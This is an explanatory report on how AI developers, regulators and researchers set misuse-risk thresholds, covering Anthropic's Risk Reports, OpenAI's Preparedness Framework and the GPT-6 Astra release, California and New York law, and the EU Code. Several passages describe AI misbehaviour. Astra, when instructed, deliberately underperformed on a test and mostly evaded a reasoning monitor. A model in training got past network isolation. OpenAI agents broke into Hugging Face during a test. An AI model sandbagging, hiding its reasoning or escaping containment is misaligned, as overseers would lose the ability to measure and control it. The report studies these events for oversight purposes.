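Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review at any time. The Next Web notes that the Trust did not demand one for the August report.

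METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed only the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on some confidential material, concludes that the report does not adequately support its rating of "very low" and finds significant problems with the rigour of the argument. This verdict doesn't apply to the sections on weapons, which rest on different evidence, but those sections also reach their ratings by weighing evidence informally and choosing a word to describe the risk.

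Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, review a draft of the August section on misalignment, with access to internal messages and code. The 24-minute review described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that the company had removed an informative incident entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without fully addressing them. Mythos 5 is not an independent assessor, because Anthropic made it, but it had access to far more of the record than most outsiders get.

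Mowshowitz thinks better of the reports than of the practices they describe. He credits Anthropic with disclosing embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet, but he objects mainly to the changing thresholds. He now expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model seems dangerous even when it hasn't crossed one. If he is right, people outside these companies should pay less attention to the wording of a threshold than to the judgement of whoever applies it, even though thresholds were supposed to make that judgement matter less.

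The Risk Reports contain little evidence about attackers. Anthropic's later *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) offers some. It describes notable misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The cases confirm that some people try to misuse the models, but Anthropic can report only what it detects, and for the first five months of that period it neither blocked nor logged its contractors' requests.

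## OpenAI's capability levels and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's Risk Reports describe in a word or two how much risk remains after safeguards. OpenAI's published decisions depend mainly on what a model can do, because each capability level requires particular safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy OpenAI first issued in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, defines these levels. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the highest level for cybersecurity.

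### Severe harm and the two levels

The framework addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals" rather than thousands.

Under this definition, a purely financial cyberattack has to do much more damage to count than an attack that kills people. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used, 2,000 deaths are worth $17.5 billion, less than a tenth of $200 billion. OpenAI also doesn't state whether the harm must come from one event or over what period to count it.

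The company tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing dangers, while a model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger. For the two areas that concern misuse most directly, the levels are:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
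| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and have strong safeguards against misuse before release | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

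For biology, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. This avoids the problem that worried Williams and colleagues, where each release adds a little risk to a rising baseline. But a model can count as High even if it adds nothing to what attackers can already get from other models. OpenAI takes those models into account later, when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient. It may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first find that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

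### The missing probability

Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework contains no probability at which the risk becomes small enough. Any of these would be compatible with its wording:

| Yearly chance of a $200 billion loss | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million |
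| 1 in 10,000 | $20 million |

An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

One can try to infer an acceptable probability for the Critical level. OpenAI writes that a new biological threat of that kind could cause millions of deaths. If the company would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 2,000 people, it would be accepting two expected deaths a year. For an attack that killed two million, the same number of expected deaths would mean an annual chance of one in a million. Nobody could verify that figure with present methods, since the credible interval for Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. The same inference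 can't be made for cybersecurity, because the framework refers to "catastrophe" without giving a size.

The requirement to halt development doesn't include a probability either. OpenAI must stop, however small the risk, until it has written a Critical standard, and it can then continue at whatever level of risk that standard allows.

### Treating a model as High

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a web browser and other tools, and treated it as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, because it could not rule out that the model had reached High. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a probability of severe harm with either decision.

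A test can show that a model has a capability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. Someone may get a better result later with different prompts or tools, so OpenAI regards every test result as a lower bound. When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Take an invented model whose safeguards would cost $20 million a year and prevent $200 million a year of expected harm, but only if the model really has the dangerous capability:

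| Chance that the model has the capability | Expected harm prevented | Safeguards required if the developer must be 90% sure of the capability | Safeguards required unless the chance is below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4 million | No | No |
| 30% | $60 million | No | Yes |
| 95% | $190 million | Yes | Yes |

The two rules differ only in the middle row, where the precautionary rule gives the better result. In this example, safeguards are worth their cost once the chance exceeds 10%. But at 7%, the precautionary rule would require the company to spend $20 million to prevent $14 million of expected harm. OpenAI hasn't stated how small the chance must be before it considers a capability ruled out.

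Precaution also makes the levels less informative, because a reader can't tell from the label alone whether a model has shown a capability or the capability just hasn't been ruled out. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* described the February decision as a model "achieving a high rating". OpenAI treats both ChatGPT agent and Astra, released fourteen months apart, as High in biology.

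OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored above OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, although two of those tests may have become too easy to be useful. On SecureBio's virology questions it scored 56%, or 63% if refusals count as correct, against a threshold of 31% based on human experts' scores. On the fourth test, which asks how to correct faulty laboratory procedures, it scored only 45% against a threshold of 54%, even with refusals counted as correct. Based on these results, OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra's biological capability as High "precautionarily", and added that laboratory trials might change this. The Active Site trial had already suggested that a model can score high on the virology questions without helping novices much in the laboratory.

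OpenAI used four tests for the Critical level in biology, covering skills such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra crossed none of the thresholds, and the company concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. These results are also lower bounds on the model's abilities, so OpenAI must have had some idea of how much remaining doubt it could accept.

### Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity

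On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still unreleased. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence was a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue.

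OpenAI was already tightening security because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to both developments. OpenAI had paused one stage of training for its latest release models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

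On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can develop attacks from known software flaws.
- Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
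- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks.

This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI has for biology, because the experts could watch Astra do the dangerous task itself. In biology, developers have to rely on exam questions and harmless stand-ins. But the first definition of Critical requires success against "many" critical systems. The published examples concern browser software and one operating system, so someone had to judge that Astra could do the same elsewhere.

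Neither the announcement of 7 August nor *Path to Astra* contains a probability of severe harm or an estimate of expected damage. OpenAI still concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

### A threshold set in advance and a standard written afterwards

OpenAI left the Critical threshold in place as Astra approached it, and the definition it quoted in August and September almost exactly matched the one from April 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its threshold for novel weapons a few months before reporting that its models did not meet the new version. OpenAI also accepted an unwelcome label for a model it wanted to sell, and delayed parts of its development.

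But OpenAI had not settled in advance what a Critical model would need. In the 2025 framework, it wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it. The 1 September announcement linked to the April 2025 version. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as 29 pages long, eight pages longer than the April 2025 version, so OpenAI may have issued an edition in between.

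Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how strictly one reads the order to halt. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, at least if "cannot rule out" Critical has the same consequences as Critical. On a looser reading, OpenAI met the condition by specifying stricter controls and stopping only the work that fell short of them. The framework doesn't require the company to publish the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether it existed before Astra did.

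Writing the standard late is defensible, because in 2025 nobody knew exactly what a Critical model would be able to do, and the break-in at Hugging Face exposed weaknesses that an earlier standard might have missed. But a company that writes the standard after seeing the result can tailor the standard to that result, which Koessler and colleagues wanted advance commitments to prevent. The framework constrained how OpenAI classified Astra but not its decision to release the model.

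### Were the safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but not with creating attacks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists further restrictions, including encrypting saved copies of the model. In a risk model, these measures would reduce the number of attackers who can use the dangerous functions and the chance that someone steals the weights.

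*Path to Astra* evaluates misuse safeguards mostly by comparing Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around refusals and Sol refused 59%, so the failure rate fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI chose difficult requests for this test, and it also uses classifiers and account monitoring, so the result doesn't mean that 8.5% of attackers would succeed. But someone who can try ten independent requests, each with an 8.5% chance of working, has a 59% chance of getting at least one answer.

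To turn such results into an estimate of harm, OpenAI would need to know how much time the whole set of safeguards adds to an attack, as in Clymer and colleagues' method. One of the framework's suggestions is to measure what red teams achieve with given resources. OpenAI is also supposed to set a level of effectiveness for each safeguard. *Path to Astra* shows that the safeguards improved, but it doesn't state what refusal rate Astra had to reach, so a reader can't tell whether the improvement was enough.

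AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the April 2025 version had a more sensible structure than the old one, but that its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so weren't much of a commitment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risk. The framework describes the kinds of evidence the company would consider, but OpenAI could consider all of it and still have no agreed point at which to refuse a release.

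The Critical level also requires safeguards during development. On 20 September, less than three weeks after *Path to Astra*, a model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The incident is evidence about containment rather than misuse by customers, but it shows how soon a judgement that safeguards are adequate can prove wrong when it covers many training systems at once.

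### For and against capability levels

OpenAI says it created the framework to help identify progress in capabilities and plan how to respond as new ones emerge. It releases models often, so it wants automated tests that it can repeat for each one, with slower expert studies to check the test results. In August, a few days of testing were enough to change how it handled Astra. A quantitative risk model like those of Murray and colleagues takes much longer to build.

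Whether a model has reached a capability level can also be hard to dispute. If it produces a working attack on an unknown flaw, the software's maintainers can confirm it, whereas any estimate of how many people want to attack a power grid is open to doubt. This advantage is largely confined to cybersecurity. In biology, the levels depend on words such as "meaningful", and specialists disagree about whether good exam results translate into laboratory success.

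The tests also measure a model's abilities accurately only if it tries its best. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. The company concluded that if Astra tried to hide its abilities in this way, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it hid anything in the real tests, but it does weaken the case for relying on low scores, such as those that kept Astra below the Critical level in biology. The cybersecurity finding isn't affected, because a model can't fake a working attack by trying less hard.

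A capability level alone also doesn't measure how much harm a model is likely to cause. Suppose two models both reach Critical in cybersecurity. One is given only to software companies, which use it to repair flaws, and the other is released publicly with weak safeguards. The first might reduce the expected damage from cyberattacks, while the second might greatly increase it. The level also stays the same when defences improve, for instance after defenders have spent a year using models like Astra to repair important software. An assessor would need a risk model to account for either effect.

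### Towards safety cases

Since the Astra release, OpenAI has begun to ask for fuller safety arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI paused in August. OpenAI would like this documentation to eventually meet the standard of a safety case, but doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably.

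By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. OpenAI had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. A safety case could include the missing probability, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing one, and it appears not to have released a revised Preparedness Framework by that date.

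OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to some internal models, data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will first examine whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring works. None is due to estimate how much harm people could do with a released model, or to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards against misuse are sufficient.

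In a later proposal, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called for industry-wide capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI completed this step for Astra only after the model had reached the level. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Companies could compute perplexity easily and compare their scores if they agreed on the text. But it is an even less direct measure of harm than a test of hacking skill, and it has much the same weakness as a limit on training compute. Two models with equal perplexity could differ greatly in what they would do for an attacker, depending on their later training and safeguards.

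## Harm thresholds in law and public commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to set limits on severe risks from their most capable models. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, each organisation promised to publish the thresholds at which a risk "would be deemed intolerable", explain how it had chosen them, and hold back a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them.

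The commitments specify no number of deaths, sum of money or probability. A company can define its thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in some other way, and should consult its own government "as appropriate". No outside body is responsible for checking whether a company keeps its commitments.

Governments also promised to do some of this work themselves. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds. They hoped to have them ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced none. The European Union, California and New York have since written rules of their own:

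| Rule | Harm it covers | Probability named | Who sets the acceptable level | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | "Severe risks", with no figures | None | Each company | Nobody in particular |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Four kinds of risk, with no figures | None | Each company, which must justify its choice | The EU's AI Office, helped by outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | None | Each company | The state attorney general |
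| New York's RAISE Act (amended 2026) | Same as California | None | Each company | The attorney general and a new state office |

### The American definitions

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to harm on the scale in the table. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A $1 billion cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although it is one of the main dangers that misuse estimates are meant to measure.

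The law excludes help that people could get in much the same form from public sources other than AI models. A developer therefore can't excuse its model on the grounds that a competitor's model gives the same answers. This avoids the rising baseline that worried Williams and colleagues.

Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They have to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but they choose those thresholds themselves. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. The law doesn't require state approval before a model's release or an independent audit.

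New York's legislature first passed a stronger rule, the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. It counted 100 deaths or serious injuries as critical harm and would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. That term doesn't specify a probability either, but courts could have clarified its meaning over time. After negotiations with the governor, legislators adopted California's definition and dropped the ban. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

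These laws cover much smaller disasters than the company policies do. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Righetti counted only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. An estimate using either threshold would leave out many events that California treats as catastrophic.

Because the threshold applies to each incident separately, it also excludes large total losses from smaller incidents. If a model contributed to ten separate $200 million thefts in a year, the losses would total $2 billion, but none of the thefts would count as a catastrophe.

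### Why a definition of harm can't settle a release

Suppose that two invented models could each contribute to a $1 billion loss:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the loss | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $10,000 |
| Chance of at least one such loss in ten years | 65% | 0.01% |

Both models could cause the same harm, so a definition based only on the size of the harm can't separate them. The word "material" in the California law might exclude Model B, but nobody can tell from the text whether it would exclude a third model with a chance of 1 in 1,000. A risk threshold of 1 in 1,000 a year for losses of this size would stop Model A and allow Model B.

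The definitions still establish which dangers a company has to assess. A company whose own policy covers only attacks that kill thousands cannot ignore one that would kill 60. But the company can decide how likely such an attack must be before it holds back a model.

### How the EU Code decides that a risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

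A provider that follows the Code first identifies the risks from its model, which must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It then writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model, builds a risk model and estimates the probability and severity of harm.

The provider then compares the results with risk tiers defined in its own safety framework. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The provider can add risk estimates to a tier's definition, but doesn't have to. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require, and justify why using the tiers keeps both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

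The comparison has to include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people might get around. For example, if a provider's second cyber tier starts at a score of 60% on some test, with a margin of ten points, a model that scores 45% stays in the first tier, while one that scores 55% needs the safeguards for the second.

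If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or withdraw the model as necessary, and then repeat the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to define it beforehand, so they can't relax it when a release is due.

A provider can meet the requirement to estimate probability with a word such as "moderate", a grid of words such as "unlikely" and "high", or ranges of percentages and euros. It must use methods that are at least state of the art, so a single word could become harder to defend as numerical methods improve. The Code is more precise about timing and security against theft. Providers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Their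 security goal must also cover outside attackers whose numbers, time and budget closely match those RAND gives for crime syndicates.

### Who checks the Code, and with what powers

By the time a provider puts a model on the market, it must normally give the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision. The report includes the risk estimates, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and the conditions under which the justification would fail. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The provider must use independent evaluators or explain why an exception applies, and it must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

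The AI Office receives all this with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The public gets at most a summary. A company such as OpenAI might therefore give the AI Office a much fuller argument for a release than the public sees.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and neither Meta nor Moonshot is on the list.

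The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to restrict or recall them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of late 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any fines under these powers.

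Whether the AI Office can challenge a company's justification depends partly on its staff. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They worried that its existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the frontier.

### Two proposals for filling the gap

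*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, recommends limits that a developer would reach well before disaster. For weapons, a model reaches the limit when it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. The difference must be more than merely detectable, so that companies aren't penalized for looking carefully for small effects. If the developer will publish the model's weights, the limit might be halfway to the level of a human expert.

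CLTC would also set some limits without crediting safeguards, since people can often bypass them. This makes sense for published weights but could be too strict for a closed model, and it would rule out a safety case like that of Clymer and colleagues.

Another recommendation is to set a stricter limit when an estimate covers fewer scenarios. If society would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year and an assessor believes the scenarios cover only half the danger, the limit for those scenarios should be 1 in 2,000 a year. This is difficult to apply because nobody knows what fraction of the danger the scenarios leave out.

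CLTC's templates contain blanks, such as an "x%" rise in the reach of misinformation, so they don't supply the missing probability. CLTC explicitly declines to set red lines. It wants governments to fill in the values and developers to show that their models stay within the resulting limits.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a discussion of a similar problem that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It defines tiers by expected harm instead of capability. In the paper's example, an 85% chance of fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might not. Caputo and colleagues would replace "minor" and "serious" with numbers of deaths or dollar amounts.

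They think this would work best for cybersecurity. Organisations already report many attacks, which gives a baseline, and AI will probably cause small losses before large ones, so assessors can use the early losses to correct their estimates. A first biological catastrophe might come without such warnings.

For some risks, the error ranges are too wide for numerical tiers. If each tier covered a factor of ten, starting at 0.1%, Righetti's interval of 0.15% to 13% for epidemics with AI would span three tiers. Caputo and colleagues would use detailed scenarios for such risks, or capability tiers if scenarios don't work either.

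They would also add a safety buffer that grows with the measurement error. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year and the estimate is 1 in 5,000. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the worst plausible value is about 1 in 1,700 and the model passes, but with a factor of ten it is 1 in 500 and the model fails. This would give developers a reason to gather better evidence. Buffers would be larger in the higher tiers, where a mistake would do more damage.

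The two proposals treat benefits differently. CLTC holds that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but it would let regulators weigh benefits against lower risks. Caputo and colleagues think that large benefits might sometimes justify releasing even a high-risk model, because withholding it also has downsides. But they find benefits even harder to measure than harms. For instance, a model may speed up medical research, but nobody can say how likely it is to help cure a particular cancer. They would therefore leave benefits out of the tiers until better methods exist.

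### Who should choose the number

Companies have the strongest technical case for setting limits because they know their models best and can revise a limit within weeks when a new danger appears. But they compete with one another, and most victims of an attack would be people outside these companies. Caputo and colleagues agree that companies have the expertise to measure risk but, like Koessler and colleagues, don't think companies should decide how much risk society accepts.

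A regulator could set the limit, compare reports from every company and combine them with secret intelligence about attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did something similar when it adopted its safety goals. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a 2024 expert survey that CLTC cites, 51–78% of respondents, depending on the risk, agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, and 62–87% expected independent audits before release to reduce risk. However, regulators can be short of staff and may become too close to the companies they oversee.

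Choosing a harm threshold is largely a value judgement, and legislatures have more democratic authority than an agency to make it. But legislatures act slowly, and a threshold written into law can become outdated. The AI Act's compute threshold applied to only a handful of models when the law passed, but the Code's chairs cite estimates that hundreds will exceed it within a few years. A limit on deaths should stay suitable for longer than a limit on computation, because a death matters as much in 2030 as in 2026. A legislature could therefore set the acceptable probability of a given death toll and leave the estimation methods, which change quickly, to a regulator.

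Insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk, so they have a stronger reason to be accurate than companies or officials do. If developers had to buy liability insurance, a riskier model would cost more to insure. But insurers would put a price on the risk without setting a limit on it, and they would cover only losses for which a court would hold the developer responsible. Policies also have a maximum payout. If the maximum were $1 billion, a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $1 billion loss would cost the insurer an expected $1 million a year, and so would the same chance of a $200 billion loss. The premium would therefore hardly reflect the larger catastrophe. Insurers could still help a regulator by estimating probabilities, as Carpenter and colleagues propose.

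Agreeing on a numerical threshold would not settle what a company should do after exceeding it. The experts in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) largely disagreed about this.

### Dividing one limit among several developers

Caputo and colleagues emphasise that people are exposed to the combined risk from all AI companies, while each company assesses only its own models. Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year. If there are five developers, dividing that limit equally allows each one to add at most a 1 in 5,000 chance a year.

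The hard part is deciding how much risk belongs to whom. Imagine that the five models are interchangeable, so that an attacker who can't use one simply uses another, and that together they add a risk of 1 in 500, twice the limit:

| Way of counting one developer's risk | Result for each developer | Within its share of 1 in 5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk that would disappear if it alone withdrew its model | Almost zero | Yes |
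| One-fifth of the total | 1 in 2,500 | No |
| The risk its model would add if it were the only one | 1 in 500 | No |

Under the first method, which measures marginal risk, all five developers pass even though the total risk is too high. CLTC calls this kind of comparison a "slippery slope", particularly for models with published weights. The third method is too strict, because every developer would fail even if the total were exactly 1 in 1,000, which is within the limit. Dividing the total avoids both errors, but it requires an estimate of the total, and no single developer has the information to make one.

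Equal shares also raise questions of fairness. When a sixth developer enters the market, the other five have to reduce their risk or the newcomer gets nothing. Shares based on revenue or number of users would favour the largest companies. Governments could auction the shares or let companies trade them, as some governments do with pollution permits, but a permit system depends on measuring emissions, and measurements of misuse risk are far less reliable.

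The AI Office is better placed than most to estimate total risk, because it receives reports from many of the leading developers. But the Code doesn't require developers to use the same units. If one company reports a "moderate" risk and another reports a 1–2% chance of €1 billion in damage, the AI Office can't add the two together.
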